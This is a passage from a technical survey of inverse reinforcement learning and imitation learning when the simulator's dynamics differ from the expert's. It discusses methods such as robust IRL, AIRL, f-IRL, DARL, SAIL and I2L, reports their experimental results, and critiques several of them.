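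Comparing rewards number by number would be misleading, because shaping can change every number without changing any decision. Skalse and Abate therefore use a STARC distance. It replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only in ways that leave the comparison between policies unchanged, scales each result to length 1, and takes half the distance between the scaled rewards. The STARC distance is 0 if the original rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. A reward that prefers some policies to others is exactly 0.5 away from a constant reward.

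They prove that if the learner's dynamics differ from the expert's at all, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. This holds for both optimal and soft-optimal experts, and whether one ranks the policies in the real environment, the simulator or a third environment. In the worst case, then, the learned reward may be about as informative as a constant.

As in the earlier example with rewards of −10 and 90, extreme values magnify a tiny error. If the learner's v is in the millions, a difference of one in a million between p and p̂ shifts the reward by whole units. This could not happen in the muddy field, because the penalty for each step was fixed and the learner could adjust only the mud penalty.

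A wrong discount factor has the same effect. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99. The learner treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ by a shaping term, 0.99 Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Under the expert's discount factor, only a shaping term with 0.98 cancels out, so 0.01 Φ(s′) is left over. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the learned reward may include a bonus of 10 for reaching that state that is not in the expert's reward. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a learner is unlikely to have exactly the right value.

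Misjudging how random the expert is does much less harm than misjudging the dynamics, because it only rescales the reward. But small errors in the observed policy can do even more harm than errors in the dynamics. An expert with only a slight preference between outcomes behaves almost the same whichever outcome it prefers, so a small sampling error can completely reverse the inferred ranking of policies.

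These results concern the worst case, where a single pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. They don't measure how often a real learner would go so wrong. The distance is also strict because it compares how two rewards rank all policies, including terrible ones that nobody would use, so two rewards can be far apart and still have the same best policy. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards may exclude the problematic pairs, provided the true reward remains in the set.

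Such a restriction would exclude rewards in the millions, but it would not have prevented the mud penalty, because −3 is a modest value and a dislike of mud is plausible. For a simulator with ordinary errors, a plausible but wrong reward seems a more realistic worry than an extreme one. Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned rewards carefully and designing algorithms that cope with misspecification, such as the one by Viano and colleagues.

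### Training against the worst plausible simulator

An engineer may know roughly how inaccurate a simulator is without knowing in which way. Viano and colleagues train the learner to cope with every version of the dynamics within some margin. They set the margin with a number α between 0 and 1. The uncertainty set contains all dynamics of the form

α T + (1 − α) T̄,

where T is the simulator's dynamics and T̄ can be anything. With α = 0.95, every action has its simulated effect at least 95% of the time, and anything may happen in the remaining 5%. The distance from the simulator is at most 2(1 − α), or 0.1. The learner has to match the expert's visits under the worst dynamics in this set.

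The simulator can run only its own physics, so the method replaces the worst dynamics with an opponent. At each step, the learner chooses the action with probability α. Otherwise, the opponent chooses it, aiming to lower the learner's return. Any simulator can run this because it disturbs the action rather than the physics. In the 2020 paper, the replacement is not exact, because T̄ can send the agent anywhere, while the opponent can cause only what some available action would cause. The game against the opponent may therefore be easier than the original problem.

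Training repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how often the learner and the opponent, sharing control, visit each state in the simulator.
2. Raise the reward of states that the expert visited more often than this pair, and lower the reward of states that the expert visited less often.
3. Solve the game for the new reward. The learner takes a soft-optimal policy against the opponent's most damaging replies, and the opponent takes the action that hurts the learner most.

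At the end, the engineer discards the opponent and keeps the learner's policy. The method uses only the states in the demonstrations and does not interact with the expert's environment again.

In the slip example, this solves the problem if α is right. With α = 0.95, the opponent chooses the bad action 5% of the time, which accounts for all of the expert's slips. The learner can then always choose the good action while the pair's combined visits still match the expert's. When the learner acts without the opponent, its loss is 0 instead of 0.9. With α = 0.97, the opponent accounts for only some of the slips, and the loss is 0.37. With α = 0.90, the opponent interferes too often for the pair to reach the good state 95% of the time, so the pair can't match the expert.

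The method generally has a weaker guarantee than ordinary training. When a match exists, its bound has an extra term, 2(1 − α) R_max / (1 − γ)², which raises the figure in the earlier calculation from 9 to 19 if α = 0.95. Viano and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that the robust bound can be better when an exact match is impossible. The evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

The experiments used four grid worlds with different rewards and a fifth in which the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. The agent moves one cell at a time, but noise sometimes sends it to a random cell instead. The probability of this was 0, 5 or 10% in the learner's environment and between 0 and 20% in the expert's, so the ℓ1 distance between the two environments' transition probabilities reached almost 0.4. The learner was scored on its return under the true reward in its own environment.

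As the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, the ordinary method's return fell roughly linearly. The robust method's return, with the best of four values of α, stayed close to that of a learner that knew the true reward. With 5% noise in the learner's environment, α = 0.95 kept performance steady until the expert's noise passed 10%, and α = 0.90 until it passed 15%. In each case, the extra noise the method could tolerate equals the opponent's share of control, 1 − α.

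Both methods did well when the expert's environment was the less noisy of the two. This fits the slip example, since an expert who rarely slips gives the learner few slips to copy. The robust method was sometimes slightly worse in this case because it guarded against disturbances that the expert had never faced.

These tests suit the method because the mismatch is random interference with the agent's moves, and the opponent interferes in much the same way. The experiments score only policies, so they do not show whether the learned reward is any closer to the expert's.

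### Back in the expert's environment

Doing well in the simulator is of limited use if the policy is meant for a real robot. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) trains the policy in the simulator and then tests it, without further training, in the environment where the expert acted. A policy that matches the expert's movements under the simulator's inaccurate physics may fail this test.

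Their method adds the opponent to a version of GAIL that learns from states alone. The discriminator compares the expert's pairs of consecutive states with those that the learner and opponent produce together. The learner tries to raise the resulting reward, and the opponent tries to lower it. The 2022 paper also shrinks the uncertainty set to the dynamics that such an opponent can produce, which makes the game and the set exactly equivalent.

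The experiments use five standard tasks with simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a one-legged hopper. The standard version of each body stands in for the real world and provides 10 demonstrations. The learner trains for about 3 million steps on a body whose mass or joint friction is between half and twice the standard value, then must control the standard body.

The researchers changed the mass on five tasks and the friction on three, giving 40 comparisons, including those with a multiplier of 1, which changes nothing. The best robust version outperformed ordinary training in 36 of them. The exceptions were the hopper trained with reduced friction and a swimming robot trained with reduced mass. Policies from the robust method also held up better when the researchers varied the mass and friction of the test body.

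The comparison favors the robust method in a way the count doesn't show, because its best result was chosen from seven values of α, while the ordinary method had only one setting. Each score was an average over three runs, and the best of seven noisy scores tends to be high by luck. Viano and colleagues found no sign of this bias when they repeated some runs with new random seeds, but those runs were on a simpler navigation task.

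The robust method also did better in all eight comparisons where the training and test bodies were identical. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than handling a mismatch, perhaps the choice of α or a general benefit from training with disturbances. For the cheetah, the best α on the unchanged body was 0.999 in the friction results and 0.98 in the mass results, although the two situations are the same, so differences that small may be mostly noise.

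The theory does not cover these tests either. In every member of the uncertainty set, the simulated outcome of an action has a probability of at least α. A heavier body moves differently at almost every step, so its dynamics lie outside the set unless the opponent has complete control. The experiments support only the more modest idea that a policy trained with interference also tolerates a somewhat different body.

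### The price of caution

A learner that expects interference may avoid good options. Suppose a 10-step path runs beside a drop, a safe path takes 14 steps, and the penalty for falling equals that of 100 steps. If an opponent controls 5% of the steps and can push the walker over, the chance of a fall on the short path is about 40%. The learner will take the safe path, and would do so even if the opponent controlled only 0.5% of the steps. If the real ground is firm, the learner will waste 4 steps on every trip.

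The best value of α therefore depends on how wrong the simulator is. Viano and colleagues found in their grid worlds that an opponent weaker than the mismatch gave little protection, but making it too strong also lowered the score. They recommend giving the opponent a share of control equal to half the ℓ1 distance, which an engineer can estimate by running a safe policy in both environments and comparing the results.

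In the 2022 experiments, the researchers instead tested the trained policy for each value of α once in the expert's environment and kept the best. This needs far less real-world practice than training there, but it still requires running several policies that may be bad on the real machine.

An opponent that is equally strong everywhere also cannot represent an error in only one place. If the opponent in the muddy field can make the walker stand still, it would have to control three quarters of all steps to slow the simulated short cut from 1 step to an average of 4. But this would also slow the detour from 2 steps to 8, so the short cut would still look twice as fast. To explain why the walker went around, the learner would still have to infer a dislike of mud that the walker doesn't have.

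## Rewards designed to ignore the dynamics

The false penalty for mud arises when a learner uses simulated physics to explain real behaviour. One way to avoid it is to learn the reward in the environment where the expert acted, then reuse it elsewhere. But a reward that fits the original environment may already include the consequences that actions had there, which is the problem of shaping. Several methods try to keep those consequences out by limiting what the reward can depend on.

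### A separate term for shaping

In its simplest form, AIRL's discriminator learns a function f(s, a) that converges to the expert's advantage, which can mislead a learner once actions have different outcomes. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward the engineer wants, and it depends only on the state. The other two terms form a shaping term with h as the potential. h can supply any shaping the discriminator needs to recognise the expert, so g doesn't have to. The discriminator is still exp f / (exp f + π), and training follows the same cycle as GAIL's, in the expert's environment. Each discriminator step adjusts g and h, while π(a | s) comes directly from the current policy. Afterwards the engineer keeps g and uses it to train a new policy in the new environment.

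In the example with swapped outcomes, L leads from A to X, which is worth 1 per step, and R leads to Y, which is worth 0. The discriminator has to give L about 0 and R about −9. It can do this if g is 1 in X and 0 elsewhere, and h is the value of each state: 9 in A, 10 in X and 0 in Y. Moving from A to X then scores 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and moving from A to Y scores 0 + 0 − 9 = −9. After the swap, g is still 1 in X, so a new policy picks R, which now leads there. If g could also depend on the action, it could include the −9 for R, and h would not prevent this.

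When the reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as f. Fu and colleagues prove that in this setting, if the states are sufficiently connected, a perfectly trained g equals the expert's reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant. With random outcomes the fit is generally imperfect, because the ideal f is the same for every outcome of an action while h(s′) changes with the outcome. In that case, Fu and colleagues treat f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

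### When a state-only reward is unique

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if, under each of those dynamics, it leads to the same optimal policy as the expert's reward. They prove two theorems for experts whose reward depends only on the state.

According to the first, if the dynamics are decomposable, a state-only reward that explains the expert's policy must equal the expert's reward plus a constant, so it works under any dynamics. Dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

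Two rewards that explain the same policy differ by a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a potential assigned to each state. If both rewards depend only on the state, this term must be the same whichever action the agent takes in s, so all the states that can follow s must have the same potential. Call two states linked if they can both follow the same state. If chains of these links connect all the states, every state has the same potential, and the shaping term only adds a constant to the reward. That constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but if the task ends at the goal, a positive constant rewards the agent for taking longer to get there.

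The condition fails in environments that alternate between groups of states. Suppose a delivery van drives from its depot to customer A or customer B, then always returns to the depot. The expert's reward is 1 for each visit to A and 0 otherwise. A and B are linked because the depot leads to both, but no state leads to both the depot and a customer. A learner can therefore add any number c to the reward of the depot and subtract c/γ from the rewards of A and B. With γ = 0.9 and c = 10, the rewards become 10 at the depot, −10.1 at A and −11.1 at B. The extra 10 at the depot cancels the 11.1 subtracted one step later, which discounting reduces to 10, so the choice between A and B stays the same. Cao and colleagues use this construction in a proof about periodic environments.

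If the van may now also wait at the depot, the learned reward makes it wait there forever, collecting 10 per step, and never visit A. If the expert had been free to wait but had not waited, the demonstrations would have ruled out this bonus. Fu and colleagues accordingly note that the condition holds if the agent can stay put in every state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

Links between states are not enough when outcomes are random, although the theorem is stated for random dynamics too. Suppose every action in every state leads to the same coin toss between two states. The states are linked, but actions make no difference, so any state-only reward explains the expert's behaviour. The proof requires all possible next states to have equal potentials, whereas random dynamics require only that the average potential is the same for every action. Actions must therefore differ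 enough in where they lead. The random 16-state environments, where AIRL recovered the true reward, are very favourable in this respect. Equal averages for four actions in each of 16 states give 48 equations for 16 potentials, and with randomly drawn transitions a constant potential is almost certainly the only solution.

The second theorem is a converse, that a reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This holds for rewards of the form r(s, a) because, if all actions in some state led to the same next state, a reward that favoured one of them would change the agent's choice. Fu and colleagues also state the theorem for rewards that depend on the next state, but there it is false, because shaping with the state actually reached leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics.

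Neither theorem rules out transfer for a reward that depends on actions. If the expert dislikes effort, for example, the expert's reward depends on actions and remains correct in every environment. But demonstrations from one environment don't determine that reward.

Both theorems also assume that the learner trains under the dynamics that produced the demonstrations. In the muddy field example, the false penalty can depend only on the state, so restricting g to states would not exclude it.

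### A changed maze and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks, using demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. In the first, a point must reach a goal in a small maze. The way round the wall is on the left during reward learning and on the right afterwards. In the second, a four-legged "ant" runs forwards, and the researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs. They compared AIRL with GAIL and with GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. Scores in the table are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

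| What the new environment reuses | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the changed maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently, and it performed almost as well as training on the true reward. Rewards that could depend on actions sent the agent along its old path, which was now blocked, and so did GAIL's policy. State-only AIRL was also the only method to make progress on the disabled ant. The original ant had run sideways, but the disabled ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. It could not have copied this gait from the demonstrations, so the reward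 must have captured something about moving forwards.

Even so, the ant scored only 41% of what the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward. Either the learned reward was somewhat wrong or it was harder to optimise. GAN-GCL's failures are weak evidence about transfer, because it also did badly on most tasks when nothing changed.

In these experiments, Fu and colleagues limited g to a linear function of the state and used a neural network for h. A linear reward has little room to overfit, but it suits only tasks whose goal is simple to express in the chosen state variables.

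### Tasks that price effort

A state can describe goals such as reaching a place or running forwards, but many real tasks also involve effort, comfort or force. Suppose a person can move a block to its mark with a gentle push or a hard shove, and both take one step and end in the same state. Any state-only reward gives the two actions equal value, so a soft-optimal learner shoves half the time, even if the person never does. Luo and colleagues consider the state-only assumption too strict because it doesn't hold in every environment.

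Restricting the reward to states can therefore prevent imitation even when the dynamics stay the same. With 16 states and 4 actions, a state-only reward has 16 free parameters and a policy has 48, so most policies are not soft-optimal for any state-only reward. Engineers can test the learner in the expert's own environment. If it cannot match the expert there, either the state-only assumption is wrong or training has failed.

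Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on a simulated half-cheetah, whose standard reward includes a penalty for effort. AIRL scored 1,839.8 when its reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could not, while the expert scored 1,811.2. The restriction lowered scores much less on three other tasks. On the ordinary ant task, for example, the score fell from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3.

One could include the last action in the state so that g can reward or penalize it. But if the new state and the last action together determine the previous state, as they often do in deterministic environments, g can also express a shaping term, which brings back the original problem.

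### Matching state visits

In AIRL, f has to serve as both a classifier and a reward. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, give the two jobs to separate networks. The reward is a state-only function, and the aim is to make the soft-optimal policy for that reward visit states as often as the expert does. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, with an entropy bonus.
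2. Train a discriminator on states alone. The ratio D / (1 − D) estimates how many times as often the expert visits a state as the policy does.
3. Adjust the reward to bring the two patterns of visits closer together.

For the third step, Ni and colleagues derive a formula for how the mismatch in visits changes with the reward. The formula is a covariance over the policy's trajectories. Following it raises the reward of trajectories with many states that the expert visits more often than the policy does. Once the visits match, the reward stops changing but still favours some states over others, whereas GAIL's reward ends up the same for every state and action. The derivation uses the product formula for trajectories, so it is exact only for deterministic dynamics. The argument that the learned reward is the expert's relies on Fu and colleagues' first theorem, so it needs the same conditions.

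The researchers first tested whether the reward could train a new policy from scratch in the same environment. With one demonstration, the new policies reached 93% of the expert's return on a one-legged hopper, 88% on a two-legged walker, 102% on the half-cheetah and 82% on the ant. The half-cheetah result suggests that AIRL's low score there was due more to training than to the missing effort penalty.

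Ni and colleagues then repeated the disabled-ant test. f-IRL scored 141.1, and their version of maximum-entropy IRL, also with a state-only reward, scored 145.5, so matching state visits brought no visible advantage in transfer over the older objective. The comparison with AIRL is even weaker, because they seem to have copied the scores for AIRL, GAIL and the true reward instead of running the methods again. The scores they give for AIRL and the true reward are exactly those in Fu and colleagues' paper, and their GAIL score for the ant is the one that paper reports for the maze.

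### The choice of training algorithm

When Ni and colleagues ran AIRL themselves, on imitation without transfer, it achieved 1% of the expert's return or less on three tasks and 19% on the half-cheetah, despite extensive tuning. AIRL does far better in the *Benchmark Summary* for a software library called imitation. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and the expert scores 1, it averages 0.98 on the ant, 0.92 on the hopper and 0.63 on the half-cheetah over ten runs. The environments are not identical, but a gap this large suggests that the difference comes from the implementation.

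One difference may be the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. Ni and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses data from earlier policies. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) compared SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's data. They tested all four pairings of an algorithm for learning the reward with an algorithm for reusing it. The five transfer tests used the original maze and disabled ant, two harder mazes, and an ant with legs twice as long.

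Learning the reward with PPO and reusing it with SAC worked best in every test, and performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reward learning needs the stability that fresh data provides, while training the new policy benefits from SAC's efficient use of old data. If they are right, some reports of poor transfer with AIRL result from the choice of algorithm, not a flaw in the form of the reward.

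Their theoretical argument for the same conclusion is unsound. They replace decomposability with a condition on the rank of P − I, where P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. They show that large random matrices almost always meet this condition. But the delivery van example also meets it, since its P − I has rank 2 for three states, and its reward is not unique. So only the experiments support the conclusion that the algorithm is at fault.

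### Discriminators that forget

A discriminator with a state-only reward can still forget the poor policies from early in training. To reduce this forgetting, Fu and colleagues added policy data from the previous 20 rounds to the discriminator's training data.

Luo and colleagues measured the effect on the half-cheetah. They ran GAIL and saved the discriminator every five rounds. They also trained a separate policy on the true reward and saved its data at every stage, from clumsy first attempts to skilled running. They then scored all of this policy's data with each saved discriminator. Early discriminators identified poor behaviour well, but those from the end of training often classified it as the expert's and gave it a higher reward than good behaviour.

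Their method, DARL, averages the rewards from discriminators saved every five rounds over 500 rounds of training. It is also designed to hide the dynamics from the discriminators. Two separate networks encode the state and the action, and the discriminator receives only these codes. Another network is trained to predict the next state from the codes. Training penalises codes that make the true next state easier to predict than one drawn at random from the data. If the next state can't be predicted from the codes, the discriminator can't base a shaping term on it.

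DARL's reward can depend on the action, so in principle it can be lower for actions that take more effort. But DARL has no guarantee like AIRL's, and its codes cannot hide all information about the next state. In the swapped example, X always leads to X and Y always leads to Y. Codes that revealed nothing about the next state could not distinguish X from Y, so no reward based on them could be higher for X. Luo and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the weight of the penalty. On the half-cheetah, with no penalty, a policy could learn from the reward under the original dynamics but learned nothing after the dynamics changed. Too large a penalty removed useful information.

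In the transfer tests, gravity for each episode was picked at random from 20 strengths drawn from between about half and nearly twice the Earth's. The tests measured how often a policy update moved the returns on the learned and true rewards in the same direction. With DARL's reward, this happened in 91 to 94% of updates on the ant, half-cheetah, hopper and walker, compared with 29 to 61% for state-only AIRL and 63 to 87% for the best alternative on each task. Policies trained on DARL's reward also came close to the performance of those trained on the true reward.

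The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each reward was judged on the policies it had produced. Luo and colleagues also used PPO both to learn and to reuse the rewards, a combination that Zhang and colleagues report worked only in the simplest maze. AIRL might have done better here if SAC had been used when reusing its reward.

### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

A reward can identify the goal correctly and still do little to help a learner that starts far from it. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods tend to produce such rewards. These methods raise the reward along the demonstrations and lower it elsewhere, so an agent in a state the demonstrations don't cover gets a low reward whichever way it moves.

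BC-IRL evaluates a reward by how closely a policy trained on it matches the expert. It first updates the policy with a PPO step on the current reward. It then measures the error between the updated policy's actions and the expert's in the demonstrated states, and calculates how a small change in the reward would have changed that error through the policy step. If a higher reward in some state would have brought the policy closer to the expert, the algorithm raises it. Because the policy explores during training, the reward also has to guide it usefully in states outside the demonstrations.

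In a simple navigation task with four demonstrations, BC-IRL learned a reward shaped like a bowl around the goal, while AIRL's formed an X along the demonstrated paths. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from different starting points. The average squared final distance from the goal was 0.04 for BC-IRL, 0.36 for maximum-entropy IRL, 0.53 for AIRL and 1.04 for f-IRL. AIRL's figure was very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.78 from only three runs. That figure fell to 0.08 when AIRL's new policy got three times as much training, so its reward had the right goal but gave poor guidance. The new policy was trained on only AIRL's g, without h, which might have supplied some of that guidance without changing the best policy.

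Another test used a simulated robot arm that had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a 20 cm cube. When the goals could lie anywhere in a 55 cm cube, new policies trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for AIRL's reward. AIRL's original policy succeeded 38% of the time without retraining, so reusing AIRL's reward was no better than reusing its policy. In a task with a three-fingered robot and one demonstration, BC-IRL finished about half as far from the goal as AIRL.

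These tests changed the starting points and goals but not the dynamics, so they don't show whether BC-IRL's rewards still work when the physics changes. The method also has to learn in an environment that behaves like the expert's, because it scores a reward by whether the resulting policy copies the expert's actions. On a slippery simulated table, it would favour a reward that makes the learner push the block as hard as the person did on the rough table, which would send the block past the mark.

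## Matching the states the expert reached instead of the actions taken

On the slippery simulated table, a gentler push could move the block along the same path to the same mark. A learner can aim for the demonstrated states and find its own actions to reach them. Liu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning*, give the example of a slow robot learning to cross a maze from a fast one. The slow robot can't match the fast one's speed, but it can still follow the recorded route. Since the learner doesn't use the expert's actions, demonstrations can come from videos or from a person moving a robot's arm by hand.

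Most of these methods aim to reproduce the expert's behaviour. They train the learner on a reward that, unlike the one f-IRL learns, is not meant for use elsewhere.

### Single states or pairs of states

A learner can match the expert's single states or pairs of consecutive states. Burnwal and colleagues show the weakness of matching single states with an expert that moves clockwise around a circle. A learner that moves anticlockwise visits every position just as often, so single states can't distinguish it from the expert. Pairs of consecutive states would reveal the difference.

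Matching pairs of consecutive states has a different weakness, which *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) illustrates with a grid. The expert moves diagonally from corner to corner, but the learner can move only horizontally and vertically. The learner can visit every cell the expert visits, but it can't reproduce any of the expert's moves. GAIfO, a version of GAIL, trains its discriminator on these pairs. Because only the expert moves diagonally, the discriminator can learn to tell the two apart perfectly, and its reward then no longer indicates which of the learner's own moves are better.

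Adding velocity to the state distinguishes the two directions around the circle, but it has the same problem because the slow robot cannot reach the fast robot's states.

### I2L: imitating the learner's own best attempts

Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, put a surrogate between the expert and the learner. In their method, indirect imitation learning (I2L), the learner imitates those of its own past trajectories whose states most resemble the expert's. These trajectories happened in the training domain, so they are possible there, and the learner has a record of the actions. Training repeats four steps:

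1. The current policy acts in the training domain and generates trajectories.
2. A critic, which is a network that scores states, takes training steps towards scoring the expert's states higher than those in a buffer of five saved trajectories.
3. Each new trajectory gets the average score of its states. If this beats the lowest score in the buffer, the new trajectory replaces the old one.
4. AIRL's discriminator trains with the buffer in place of the expert, and the policy trains on the resulting reward.

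Limiting how quickly the critic's score can change between nearby states keeps the scores useful when the learner's states and the expert's don't overlap. Under this limit, the largest possible gap between the learner's and expert's average scores is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the states in one set would have to move to turn it into the other.

The justification for using a surrogate is a lower bound. If f is AIRL's learned function and L limits how quickly f can change, then

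average f over the expert's pairs ≥ average f over the buffer's pairs − L × W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of state-action pairs. Raising the right-hand side therefore raises a floor under the quantity that ordinary IRL would maximise. However, the algorithm can compare only states, because the demonstrations contain no actions. When the dynamics differ, the right actions differ too, so W can stay large even if the states match exactly. Gangwani and Peng found that the gap between the two sides generally shrank during training, but they measured it using separate experts trained in the learner's environment, not the expert that gave the demonstration.

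The learned function f reflects the data in the buffer. If its form is unrestricted, f converges to the surrogate policy's advantage under the simulator's dynamics, so it is unsuitable for reuse under other dynamics.

The experiments used four simulated bodies and one demonstration of 1,000 states for each. The learner's environment had half the gravity, twice the body density, or three times the joint friction of the expert's. On the half-cheetah, doubling the density reduced the score of GAIL with a state-only discriminator from 5,974 to 923, while I2L's fell from 5,240 to 3,975. On the hopper with high friction, GAIL fell from 2,130 to 810 and I2L from 2,751 to 2,084. Gangwani and Peng chose these two cases to show how badly GAIL can do. On the ant in low gravity, I2L's score also fell to 1,617, about half its usual score, but was still higher than GAIfO's 594.

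### SAIL: a suggested action and a reward for familiar states

I2L relies on trial and error to produce a good attempt. Liu and colleagues' state alignment-based imitation learning (SAIL) also determines which action to try, using two networks.

The first network takes the current state and predicts where the expert would go next. It is a variational autoencoder, which passes its input through a noisy code, and the noise makes its predictions for neighbouring states almost the same. The predicted state is therefore on the demonstrated path even if the learner has drifted slightly off it. The second network, an inverse dynamics model, takes the current and predicted states and outputs the action that should move this particular learner from one to the other. It trains on the learner's own experience, starting with random actions.

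Liu and colleagues call this local alignment. It fails far from the demonstrations, where the first network has no data to base a prediction on. SAIL therefore adds global alignment, which uses a critic similar to I2L's and rewards the learner for reaching states the critic scores highly. The critic isn't enough on its own either, because it ignores the order of the states. An expert that runs 100 laps and a learner that runs 10 in the same time have roughly the same distribution of positions. SAIL combines the two by training the policy on the critic's reward with PPO and penalising the policy for deviating from the suggested action.

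Liu and colleagues recorded demonstrations on a standard ant and a standard swimming robot, then trained learners with altered bodies.

| Learner's body | SAIL | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, double density and motor gearing | 5,608 | 551 | −1,089 | −62 |
| Ant, front legs a quarter shorter | 3,306 | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 |
| Ant, a tenth of the density | 4,335 | 4,937 | −972 | −626 |
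| Swimmer, 2.5 times the density | 286 | 256 | 255 | 301 |
| Swimmer, a twentieth of the density | 343 | 278 | −4 | 68 |
| Swimmer, altered link lengths | 288 | 249 | 228 | 283 |

SAIL scored highest on four of the six bodies, behavioural cloning on the light ant, and AIRL on the heavy swimmer. The very low scores for GAIL and AIRL probably exaggerate the effect of the mismatch, because both methods also failed in some of Liu and colleagues' tests without a mismatch. AIRL scored 3 on an ordinary hopper, where the expert scored 3,566, and GAIL scored −176 on an ordinary half-cheetah, where the expert scored 12,294.

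SAIL was also sensitive to β, the setting that controls how strongly training regularises the autoencoder's code. On the heavy ant, it scored 5,208 with β = 0.1 but only 282 with β = 0.2 and 399 with β = 0.005. With an ordinary network in place of the autoencoder, it scored −62.

The inverse dynamics model is another weak point. Random actions produce few of the states that a skilled runner passes through, so a model trained on them may be wrong where the learner needs it. Gangwani and Peng tested an older method that uses such a model to infer the expert's missing actions and then clones them. It learned to score well in only 2 of 16 combinations of body and dynamics. SAIL keeps updating its inverse model during training, and its critic can correct some of the model's errors.

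### Demonstrations that no action can reproduce

Suppose a person shows a robot how to cross a ditch, jumping over it in eight demonstrations and using a plank bridge in two. The robot's motors are too weak for the jump, so it can't reach the point in the air above the far side of the ditch that most of the demonstrations pass through. A learner that tries to match all the demonstrations may well run to the edge, leap as far as it can and land in the ditch. Even with strong enough motors, the robot can't reach some of the demonstrated states if a wall is wider in the simulator than in reality and covers part of the demonstrated path.

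One response is to aim for the nearest state that the learner can reach. Gangwani and colleagues train an "advisor", a second policy that chooses an action for each of the expert's states. The advisor earns more reward the closer its transitions are to the demonstrated ones, and the learner then imitates the advisor. On a half-cheetah with doubled mass, the learner achieved 57% of the expert's return. The advisor acting alone achieved 19%, because it plans only one step ahead. On an ant in half gravity and a humanoid with doubled mass, neither this method nor the two it was compared with made much progress.

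The advisor's reward falls gradually with distance, as the Wasserstein critic's score does, so a near miss earns more than a distant one. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) applies a similar idea when the learner can't practise and has only recordings from a standard body. The expert is a cheetah with half a torso or an ant with two disabled legs. With a reward based on learned summaries of whole trajectories, the learner reached the expert's level, while methods that match estimated visits either failed to converge or stayed far below it.

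Getting close to the expert's state does not help at the ditch, though. The nearest reachable state to "in the air above the far side" is "in the air above the near side", and the next one is at the bottom of the ditch.

### Weighting demonstrations by feasibility

The robot would do better to ignore the jumps and copy the two bridge crossings. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, find out which demonstrations are worth copying by letting the learner try to follow them. They first train a policy in the learner's environment, rewarding it at every step for being close to where the demonstrator was at that moment. The total reward for a demonstration is

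R = −Σ γᵗ × distance(learner's state, demonstrated state),

and the weight of the demonstration is exp((R − C)/σ). C is usually the highest R of any demonstration, and σ controls how harshly the formula treats a poor match. An ordinary state-based imitation method then samples its training data in proportion to the weights.

Suppose the robot can follow the bridge crossings exactly, so R = 0, and its best attempt at a jump has R = −3. With σ = 1, a bridge crossing has weight 1 and a jump has weight 0.05. If the demonstrations are equally long, the share of jumps in the training data falls from 80% to 17%. With σ = 0.5, it falls to 1%.

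If the person had jumped every time, C would be −3 and every jump would have weight 1, so the weighting would change nothing. The method can select feasible demonstrations but can't replace missing ones. A learner that had recovered the person's reward could look for a bridge itself.

Cao, Hao and colleagues tested feasibility weighting on four simulated bodies. For each body, two demonstrators had dynamics similar to the learner's and two had very different dynamics, and the second pair supplied at least ten times as many demonstrations. Feasibility weighting had the highest average return on all four bodies, although its lead over an earlier feasibility method was not statistically significant on two. SAIL did worse than GAIL, which the researchers attribute to SAIL following demonstrations more strictly, including the ones it should ignore.

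They also had a real robot arm place a book on a shelf. Most of the demonstrations came from the arm using all seven joints, which let it reach around the books already there. The learner could use only three joints and had to reach over them. The weighted method had the highest success rate. Cao, Hao and colleagues note that weighting doesn't help when a demonstration is feasible but poor, for example when the demonstrator is less capable than the learner. A robot that could easily jump the ditch would still copy a weaker demonstrator's detour to the bridge.

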